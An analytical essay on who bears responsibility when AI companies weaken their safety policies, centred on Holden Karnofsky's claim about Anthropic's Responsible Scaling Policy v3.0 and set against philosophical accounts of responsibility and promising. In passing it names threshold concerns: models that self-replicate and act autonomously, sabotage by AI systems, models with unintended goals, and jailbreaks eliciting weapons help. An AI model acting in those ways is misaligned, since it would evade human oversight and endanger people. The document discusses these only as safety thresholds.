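# Personal responsibility for changes to AI lab safety policies

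## What a lab safety policy is, and who claimed responsibility for changing one

A safety policy sets out how an AI company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Companies also call it a framework or a responsible scaling policy. No law required the first companies to write one, so their commitments were voluntary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of Anthropic's old and new policies for the research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies in their own AI rules.

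Companies sometimes revise their safety policies to remove or loosen a condition they had placed on themselves. This report calls such a revision a weakening, whether it raises or lowers risk. Anthropic made one on February 24, 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The same day, Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who had led the drafting, wrote that he took "significant responsibility" for the change. This was a claim of responsibility, meaning a public statement by a named person that a decision is wholly or partly theirs. Judging his claim requires knowing what Anthropic had promised, what it removed, and why Karnofsky thought it should.

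### Thresholds, safeguards and the promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around "AI Safety Levels", modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level described what a model could do and what precautions that required. A chess program was at level 1 and needed none. Level 2 covered the models of 2023, which could give some information about bioweapons, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic counted harm as catastrophic if it was on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

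Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure its systems well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before releasing one, it had to have expert testers try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic did not define level 4 but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

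Regular testing was supposed to enforce the policy. Anthropic would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin, so that a model could grow fourfold between tests without crossing the actual danger threshold unnoticed. If a model triggered a test and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training while staff worked out whether the alarm was genuine. If it was false, they would write better tests and resume training; otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed.

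The procedure rested on Anthropic's general commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

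In Version 1.0, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it could not excuse a catastrophic danger from its own models by pointing to dangerous models built by others.

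Anthropic broadened the policy's escape clause in version 2.0, in October 2024. It also reorganized the policy around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger required safeguards. In a footnote to version 2.2, the last of the 2.x versions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers the case where another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so creates a serious risk for the world. Because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small, the company wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

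Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle, which seems right as a reading of the text. But the exception was in a footnote to a clause about amending the policy, while the document's opening lines described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would have seen the promise but not the exception. Journalists seem to have read it that way too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger" and didn't mention the footnote.

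### Who runs the policy inside Anthropic

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member Anthropic designates to oversee the policy. In 2023 the officer's job was mostly to make sure the company carried out its commitments and to report to the board each quarter. By version 2.2, the officer also approved decisions to train or deploy models, ruled on ambiguous passages, received staff reports of noncompliance and proposed changes to the policy. The officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold.

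Under both versions 2.2 and 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any change, and the board of directors must approve it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives Anthropic's risk assessments. Under that wording, the board must consult the Trust, but the Trust can't veto the change. Version 3.0 does give the Trust a veto when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that competitors create the risk anyway. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report containing that argument.

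### What version 3.0 took out and what it put in

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore split the old list of requirements into measures it plans to take regardless of what others do and recommendations for the whole industry, which describe what would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

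The effect differs from one threshold to the next.

| What a model can do | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Level 3 safeguards against misuse and theft | Anthropic keeps these safeguards whatever competitors do |
| Help expert teams develop far deadlier weapons | Level 4 safeguards, still unwritten | Level 3 safeguards over a wider range of uses; anything stronger is an industry recommendation |
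| Do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Level 3 security, plus a written case that risks from models with unintended goals are acceptably low | No separate threshold |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least level 4 security, against theft by states | Exploratory security research, logging of all critical AI development work, and a Risk Report with outside review; security against states is an industry recommendation |

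Anthropic also added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list. Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of the protections already in place. The requirements it weakened would have applied later.

Anthropic kept part of the pause commitment in an appendix. It will still delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. These conditions are demanding, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold.

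Anthropic replaced the general promise with more disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant further risk. The report must state the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company says it will admit to significant risk even where its own contribution looks small compared with that of rivals' models. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress on them openly.

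External review is the least substantial of the additions. Anthropic says it will work toward having outsiders with no financial interest in the company review its Risk Reports and publish their views. It commits to this only when a report covers one of those highly capable models and the public version omits too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions. Until then, Williams and Freund write, the company will be "grading its own homework". They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after reading it closely, largely because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same main sections.

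### Karnofsky's part

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and pitch it to companies. About a year after Anthropic adopted its own, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it. He joined full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The next month he started pushing for what became version 3.0.

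On the day of release, he wrote, "I take significant responsibility for this change." He added that he had led the way in developing the new policy and favored nearly everything in it, and said that the views were his own and not Anthropic's. Williams and Freund also name him as the person who led the work. He led the drafting and argued for the change, but the board had the power to approve it.

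### His case for the change

Karnofsky says that in 2023 he hoped such policies would make companies build safeguards with some urgency, give regulators working practices to copy, and help people agree on what the risks were. He says getting one company to stop on its own was never a core aim. METR's first description of the idea already included an exception for developers whose rivals rushed ahead.

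He says the policy did part of this job by making Claude much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons). Many busy teams had to cooperate on that work, and a public goal gave them a reason to. He is unsure it was worth all the effort. The problems arose with the next higher thresholds.

One problem was the effect on risk assessment. If Anthropic found that a model could substantially help a state weapons program or dramatically speed up AI research, its own policy would require it to slow down or stop, and the people assessing the models knew this. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. Outsiders have only his word for the pressure, but an entry in Anthropic's public log is consistent with it. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic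 (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, while conceding that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. This decision concerned a lower threshold, which called for a written safety case, but pressure would be likely to affect a judgment of this kind.

This seems to be his best argument, because it should worry even people who want AI companies to pause. If honest findings bring a heavy penalty, there will probably be fewer of them. But the penalty doesn't necessarily have to be removed. Someone who wouldn't face it could make the finding instead, and version 3.0 moves only slightly toward that.

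Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic had no plausible way to build the later safeguards in time, short of pausing for perhaps years or releasing models only in very limited settings. People generally took the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models reached the upper thresholds, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky cites the research organization RAND, which judged its highest security level, level 5, impossible at present.

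That evidence is a bit weaker than it looks. The standard that version 3.0 moved into the recommendations corresponds roughly to RAND's level 4, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more. In May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for the change, Anthropic still described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Either the company changed its mind over the following nine months, or the published text no longer reflected what the person working on it believed.

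Karnofsky also questions what a pause would achieve. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince anyone that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after much work, including a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped in this zone would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He does not accept that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would gain by holding back together, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME, in an interview that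 Futurism quoted, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Much of this is prediction. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred others to act, though they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance. Anthropic did delay the training of its latest model by at least six weeks in November 2026, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

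Karnofsky thinks the revised policy is better, not just a regrettable necessity. In his view, goals drive work when they are ambitious but achievable. Missing a Roadmap goal would embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews. That is a milder threat than a halt to training, but it is tied to tasks that staff can finish. He also expects Risk Reports to be more candid when a frank answer no longer triggers a shutdown.

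He argues against keeping the old promise alongside the new documents because staff need one set of priorities, and the Roadmap's differ from those of the old policy. He thought it would be worse to wait until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause, because other developers would learn that a company can scrap its commitments when they become burdensome, with little consequence. He wished the change had come sooner.

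He concedes that nothing in the new text forces a company to write a good Risk Report or Roadmap. He would have liked compulsory external review to start at a somewhat lower level of capability, and attributes the late start partly to lack of time. He says it is "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will push people as hard as the old threat of a pause. He also says he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

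The main criticism is that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause and then withdrew that commitment, which gives them less reason to trust its new commitments. Critics also fear that the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will loosen their own policies without adopting the new reporting.

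## Identify what is claimed and who made the decision

Karnofsky said, "I take significant responsibility for this change." Anyone who wants to hold him to that has to know what he meant by "responsibility", which can mean several things, and how much of the decision was his.

### What "responsible" can mean

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, used an invented sea captain to distinguish four senses of "responsibility" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). The captain is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that is part of his job (role responsibility). He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship because his conduct caused it (causal responsibility). Doctors conclude that he was sane and therefore responsible for his actions (capacity responsibility). Courts then hold him responsible, and he faces punishment and claims for damages (liability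 responsibility).

Each sense of responsibility entitles other people to something different. If someone has a role, others can demand that they carry out its duties, even before anything has gone wrong. Causal responsibility entitles others to very little by itself. Hart's captain blames the winter storms, and storms can be responsible for a shipwreck in this sense, but nobody can demand an explanation from them. Capacity is more of a precondition, since it makes no sense to argue with or blame someone who couldn't understand what they were doing. Nobody doubts that AI executives have this capacity. Liability entitles others to impose legal penalties or moral blame. Hart used the word for both, but it is clearer to keep "liability" for the law and call the moral side accountability.

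Gary Watson, in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone when it expresses what they value, and others may then judge their character by it. Accountability means being open to blame, sanction or a duty of repair. Watson argued that because these are burdens, it is fair to impose them only on someone who had a reasonable chance to avoid them.

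David Shoemaker added a third idea, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Someone is answerable if others can fairly demand their reasons, including why they did this rather than something else. Judges are answerable for their rulings in roughly this way. They have to publish their reasoning, but nobody may fine or dismiss them for an honest mistake.

### Taking on more than one's fault

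All these accounts start from what a person did or what job they held. People sometimes accept more responsibility than that, and think they should. In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf considered two equally careless drivers, one of whom happens to kill a child. Most people would think badly of that driver if he pointed out that he was no more at fault than the other and felt no worse. Wolf concluded that there is a nameless virtue of accepting the consequences of one's actions without calculating exactly how much was one's fault. She compared it to generosity. A guest who trips on a rug, breaks a vase and offers to replace it shows this virtue on a small scale.

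David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012) that taking responsibility can create new duties. He considers things at the edge of a person's control, such as the accidental results of their actions, or the conduct of their children or their country. He thinks people aren't responsible for these things to begin with, but can make themselves responsible, much as a promise creates a new duty, and sometimes ought to. They then owe explanations or apologies that nobody could have demanded otherwise.

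This suggests that a public claim of responsibility is substantive if it changes what others may ask of the claimant, or what happens to the claimant if the decision proves wrong. Saying "I take responsibility" is not substantive if it leaves the speaker in the same position as before.

### What Karnofsky claimed

Karnofsky bases his claim of responsibility on having pushed for the change and led the work on it, so the claim is mostly causal. The change is also attributable to him in Watson's sense, since he favors nearly everything in it.

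Karnofsky also makes himself answerable. His post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), runs to many thousands of words, and much of it replies to objections. Before he published it, an outsider who wanted reasons could only have asked the company. Afterwards, outsiders could ask a named person, and there was a lot of argument in the comments. His claim is therefore substantive by the first half of the standard.

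Karnofsky doesn't write what he would owe, or to whom, if version 3.0 of the policy turned out to make a catastrophe more likely. He is sure that the new policy has problems and expects a version 4.0 at some point, but he presents this as normal improvement. He admits no fault in making the change, because he thinks it was right. Wolf's and Enoch's ideas therefore fit him badly. They had in mind people who accept more responsibility than their fault or control would require, while Karnofsky claims responsibility for something he did on purpose and would do again.

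He uses the same phrase elsewhere in the post, where he comes closer to admitting a mistake. He takes responsibility for his past emphasis on protecting model weights. He still thinks protecting them is extremely important, but he now has a better sense of how hard it is against the strongest attackers, and it isn't obvious to him that it should come before other kinds of security.

Karnofsky takes responsibility for the reform but not for the misleading impression that angers critics most, that the old policy bound Anthropic to pause. He writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that." This is partly fair. The AI blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, and Williams and Freund also fault the company for failing to correct the impression.

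Karnofsky had helped to invent this kind of policy and pitch it to companies. He says he supported goals that were so hard to reach because he assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back. He also thought it useful to agree on what was desirable and "figure something out" later if time ran short. He didn't expect people to come to see the policies as hard commitments that were very difficult to revise. He is admitting a misjudgment, but it concerns 2023 and not the change he takes responsibility for.

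People also disagree about what "this change" was. Karnofsky describes it as the revision of a first version that he had always expected to change. One commenter under his post called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and argued that if the commitment had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have written that directly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly defended the old policy as a clear commitment to pause. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the philosopher Robert Long thought that someone who had talked like that should have fought the change, or should now acknowledge that "we decided to break our commitment".

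Someone can wholeheartedly take responsibility for revising a policy without taking responsibility for breaking a commitment, even if a single board decision did both. Karnofsky partly acknowledges the second when he says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, though his critics would dispute the word "implied".

He is also less enthusiastic about some parts of the new policy than others. He writes that the appendix's promises to match or wait for competitors are meant to signal intentions, and he thinks their upsides and downsides are both fairly low. He would have preferred mandatory external review to start earlier. If either the promises or the review timing turned out to be the policy's weak point, it isn't clear that his claim would cover it.

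### Pride and credit

Karnofsky can coherently take responsibility and also say he is "affirmatively excited" about the new policy, though the combination sounds a little odd because people usually take responsibility for bad things and credit for good ones. In his later book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), Shoemaker connects answerability with both regret and pride. People who feel either emotion look back at their own reasons for a decision, and others can ask them to defend those reasons in both cases.

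Responsibility differs from credit when things go badly. Someone who takes credit claims a success, and if the success never comes, they lose only the praise. Taking responsibility means remaining answerable even after a failure. An architect who signs the drawings for a building she is proud of has taken responsibility for it, because her signature will still be on them if the roof leaks.

Karnofsky wrote on the day of release, before anyone could know how the policy would work, so he can't have been claiming a success. He also expected some readers to be upset and posted where they would see it. Both facts suggest that he meant more than credit. But "I take significant credit for this change" would fit just as well with the sentences that follow, where he says only that he pushed for the change, led it and likes it. It would have helped if he had said what he would do if the Risk Reports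 turned out to be evasive, or if Anthropic kept missing its Roadmap goals.

Karnofsky may be accountable for the change even if he is right to be proud of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thinks others should hold people accountable when they break promises. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that having a good defense of a decision doesn't excuse anyone from its consequences.

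### The problem of many hands

The account so far relies on Karnofsky's own description of his part in the decision. Many people were involved in Version 3.0, so it would be easy to assign any one of them too much or too little responsibility.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

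Thompson rejected two easy answers. The hierarchical answer holds the person at the top responsible, but that person may not have known about the decision and may have inherited the procedures that produced it. The collective answer assigns responsibility to everyone in the organization, or to the organization as a whole, so no individual is held responsible.

Thompson's own approach was to hold individual officials responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, by acting or failing to act, and if neither ignorance nor compulsion excused them. He did not accept "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse. Sharing responsibility doesn't reduce anyone's part in it either. Robert Nozick had remarked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility isn't like a bucket, which holds less each time someone takes some out. In a 1983 article about government advisers, Thompson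 also resisted the idea that advisers escape responsibility because someone else makes the final decision. This is directly relevant to Karnofsky, whose job was to advise on the policy.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, inadequate testing, and the removal of hardware that would have caught the errors all contributed. Nissenbaum observed that in such cases the people whose actions led most directly to the harm often did not make the decisions. She worried that the public would get used to nobody answering for failures.

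Responsibility for a change to a safety policy should be easier to trace than responsibility for a faulty machine. Someone has to write the new text, someone has to propose it and a board has to vote on it. Outsiders know who is allowed to take each step because the company has published the procedure.

### From proposal to policy

While he developed the proposal, Karnofsky reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Jared Kaplan had taken over from his co-founder Sam McCandlish in October 2024. People who saw previews of the new policy gave Karnofsky private feedback, much of it about how different audiences would react. Staff discussed whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. For each Roadmap goal, the drafters asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought it was doable. Karnofsky calls the process "very long and effortful" and rejects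 the suggestion that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes.

None of this work put the proposal into effect. Anthropic announced in 2023 that its board had formally approved the first policy, and later versions needed the board's approval too. Version 3.0 also needed the backing of the chief executive and the officer, and the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the new text, Anthropic committed to publishing any later version by the day it takes effect, with a change log of the differences.

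These bodies overlap. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also sits on the board, so he formally took part in both proposing and approving the change. Because the Trust appoints some of the directors, it has more influence over the board than the word "consultation" suggests.

Anthropic has published little about these last steps. In its version log, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to its reasoning. The entry doesn't record who proposed the change, how the directors voted or what the Trust advised. Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for the smaller updates from 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0, where one would be most useful.

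Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic let the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These powers don't cover changes to the policy itself. Version 3.2 also formally required regular briefings for the Trust. That makes it slightly harder to assume that the Trust was well informed in February, though Anthropic may already have been briefing it regularly.

### Three tests for each person

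Thompson's criteria lead to three questions about everyone in this chain. Could they have stopped the change? Did they know what its effect would be? Would it have happened without them? The answers below are based on the published procedure and what Karnofsky has written, and some are guesses.

| Person or body | Could they have stopped it? | Did they know the effect? | Would it have happened without them? |
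|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | He had no veto, but he could have dropped the proposal | Yes, in detail | Probably, but later and in a different form |
| Staff who commented on drafts | No single person could | Mostly | Yes |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, by declining to propose it | Yes | Only with a different officer |
| Chief executive | Yes, by declining to propose it | Almost certainly | No |
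| Board | Yes, by voting against it | Probably, but Anthropic hasn't published what the directors saw | No, though one director's vote may have made no difference |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, though it could have objected | Probably, with the same gap in the record | Yes, as far as the rules go |

The entries for the officer and the chief executive assume that a proposal needs both of them, which is the natural reading of Anthropic's wording, though the company doesn't say so explicitly. The officer is also an employee, and a chief executive who badly wanted a change could presumably replace the officer.

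The hardest question about Karnofsky is whether the change would have happened without him, and his claim depends on the answer. He pushed for a year and wished the change had come sooner, which suggests it wasn't going to happen by itself. But other people at Anthropic held similar views. Kaplan defended the change to TIME. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Anthropic would also have had to pause, use its escape clause or rewrite the policy once its models reached the upper thresholds. Karnofsky probably decided when the change came and what replaced the old commitments, but it is less likely that he decided whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause.

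If so, "significant" is a fair word for his part. It also implies that other people had significant parts, though he doesn't name them. Habryka thinks the senior employees who drafted the old policy were "almost certainly" involved in the decision to change it. The people with the clearest power to stop the change were the chief executive, the officer and the directors. Karnofsky's claim doesn't reduce their responsibility, but they may face fewer questions because of it, since reporters and critics tend to go to whoever has come forward.

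Another limit of asking Karnofsky is that he can give only his own reasons, which differ from Anthropic's on one important point. In the text that the board approved, Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". Karnofsky writes, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem", and he considers learning from design flaws the main reason for the revision.

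These positions have different implications. If every developer would hold back provided the others did, Anthropic's best response might be to work for an agreement among them. That would achieve much less if some developers would take advantage of any slowdown. A critic who refuted every argument in Karnofsky's post might therefore not have refuted the board's official reason. Only the people who approved the change can say why they did, so Karnofsky can't answer for them.

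### Executives who announced a change at Google

Other companies have weakened their policies with less personal explanation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published its AI principles under his name in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025.

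James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote about the new principles the same day in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They did not mention the weapons pledge.

Manyika and Hassabis are both senior enough that they might have been able to stop the change, and both must have known what it removed. Hassabis reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. Outsiders can't tell whether either of them proposed the change, agreed to it reluctantly or only helped to explain it. They wrote as "we" throughout the announcement and claimed no particular part in the decision, though readers could easily take their names on it for a claim of responsibility. Karnofsky's two sentences about what he had done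 told his readers more. Manyika and Hassabis also never mentioned the weapons pledge, so they gave no reasons that a critic could test against it.

### A clause that nobody signed at OpenAI

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI updated its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As conditions, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also judge whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote six months earlier.

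OpenAI announced the update in an unsigned company post. The update assigns roles for decisions made under the policy: internal safety advisers make recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. If OpenAI ever used the clause, outsiders would know which offices to question, and they would know when because the company has promised to acknowledge it. They have much less information about who thought the clause was a good idea, and the three tests are hard to apply without names.

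OpenAI's approach still has merit because the company described in advance what it would have to establish before lowering its safeguards. Critics can hold it to those conditions even if they never learn who drafted the clause. Karnofsky's claim gives them a person to question but no comparable conditions. It would be better to have both, since conditions mean little if nobody has to show that they were met.

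### Amodei and the bill he had not read

Dario Amodei's case is nearly the reverse of Karnofsky's. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that a draft federal AI bill written at Anthropic leaked to the press in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded first. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and that the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought Cimino either didn't understand or wouldn't acknowledge the draft's central problem.

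On December 7, Amodei replied to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, who had written that people now had to judge Anthropic by what it did. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese press report, quotes the reply at length. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had made several mistakes and that they were ultimately his responsibility. He said it should not have packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and that the passage on how far federal law would override state law was too broad.

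He added that he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a major effort to get a real bill passed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he also said the team had gone beyond the work's intended scope.

As chief executive, Amodei could have stopped the draft, but he didn't know what was in it, and his staff evidently finished and circulated it without needing him to read it. His claim of responsibility therefore rests almost entirely on his role. Karnofsky knew the new policy in detail and led the change, but had no power to approve it. He admitted no mistakes in the change, whereas Amodei admitted mistakes in work that other people had done.

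Amodei's claim is closer to what Wolf and Enoch described, because he accepted responsibility for something at the edge of his control. But he wasn't blameless. Ignorance excuses only people who couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, and a chief executive can ask to see a draft law before staff send it to Congress. He mentioned not having read it as evidence that the project was minor, but saying so also distanced him from the text he was taking responsibility for. According to 凤凰网, that sentence set off the widest criticism.

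Thompson warned that when leaders accept responsibility for whatever happens beneath them, it can become a ritual that does them little harm and discourages people from asking who did what. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy accepted responsibility as head of the government, and his approval rating rose to 83 percent. Amodei's statement mostly avoids this problem, since he identified particular mistakes and explained how they happened. But he didn't say who decided to turn the proposals into what looked like a finished bill, or who agreed to send it out.

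He did describe how he gets involved when he thinks a bill matters. For SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, he drafted several alternative structures himself, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. His causal part in that intervention would be easy to establish, and he plainly knew what he was asking for.

Amodei wrote that if Anthropic were seriously trying to pass a federal bill, he would read every word twice, spend weeks talking to members of Congress and probably publish the text. He also said he would personally lobby for AI legislation in the coming months. These statements add substance to his acceptance of responsibility, because people can now ask him whether he has read the next draft.

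## Establish what was owed to people who relied on the old policy

Many critics of version 3.0 believe Anthropic broke its word to them. Anyone who takes responsibility for the change has to be able to answer that charge. The answer depends on whether the old policy was a promise and on what people did because of it.

### When an assurance becomes a promise

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the assurance they give the person who receives them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says an assurance binds when the speaker deliberately leads someone to expect an action, knows that this person wants to be sure of it, and is trying to make them sure, and when both of them understand all this. The speaker must then do the thing unless the other person releases them or some special justification applies.

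Scanlon thinks people have weaker duties when they create expectations without promising anything. They must take care not to mislead anyone who could lose a lot by relying on them. If they have already misled someone, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a warning will often do. After a promise, a warning isn't enough, as the lecture notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) point out. In an example of Scanlon's that the notes also discuss, a man with an embarrassing secret asks someone who knows it to promise not to tell. The man would have acted the same way without the promise, but the other person still owes it to him to keep the secret.

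Other philosophers hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normative power theories, on which people can bind themselves simply by saying that they do. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but argues that his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. The obvious example would be someone nobody believes. Some of Anthropic's critics never believed the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in it. On Scanlon's account, Anthropic may have owed him nothing, which seems odd if it gave its word to the public at large.

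### What Anthropic and its staff told people

Anthropic's texts give some support both to reading the policy as a plan and to reading it as a promise. In one version Anthropic described the policy as an internal operating procedure that also "helps inform the public of our plans and commitments". Someone who announces a plan hasn't promised to stick to it, and Anthropic didn't specify in that sentence which parts were plans and which were commitments. But it kept repeating the central commitment even as it loosened other parts of the policy. Its announcement of version 2.0, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, offered a more flexible approach "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

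Employees seem to have gone further in conversation. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He had been asking about an apparent promise that Anthropic wouldn't push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted that vague promise with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some also told him that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't achieve it.

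These conversations come close to meeting all of Scanlon's conditions, because Habryka wanted assurance, and the employees knew this and tried to give it. But Habryka is reporting private conversations from memory, and an employee talking at an event usually can't bind a company. Anthropic's own duty is clearer if it knew what its staff were saying and didn't stop them.

In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and called this kind of criticism "exceedingly lazy". When Habryka brought this up after the release of version 3.0, Hubinger said it had no bearing on the dispute because he had been explaining what the text said, not claiming that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka compared this to a website operator who assures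 a user that the site's privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

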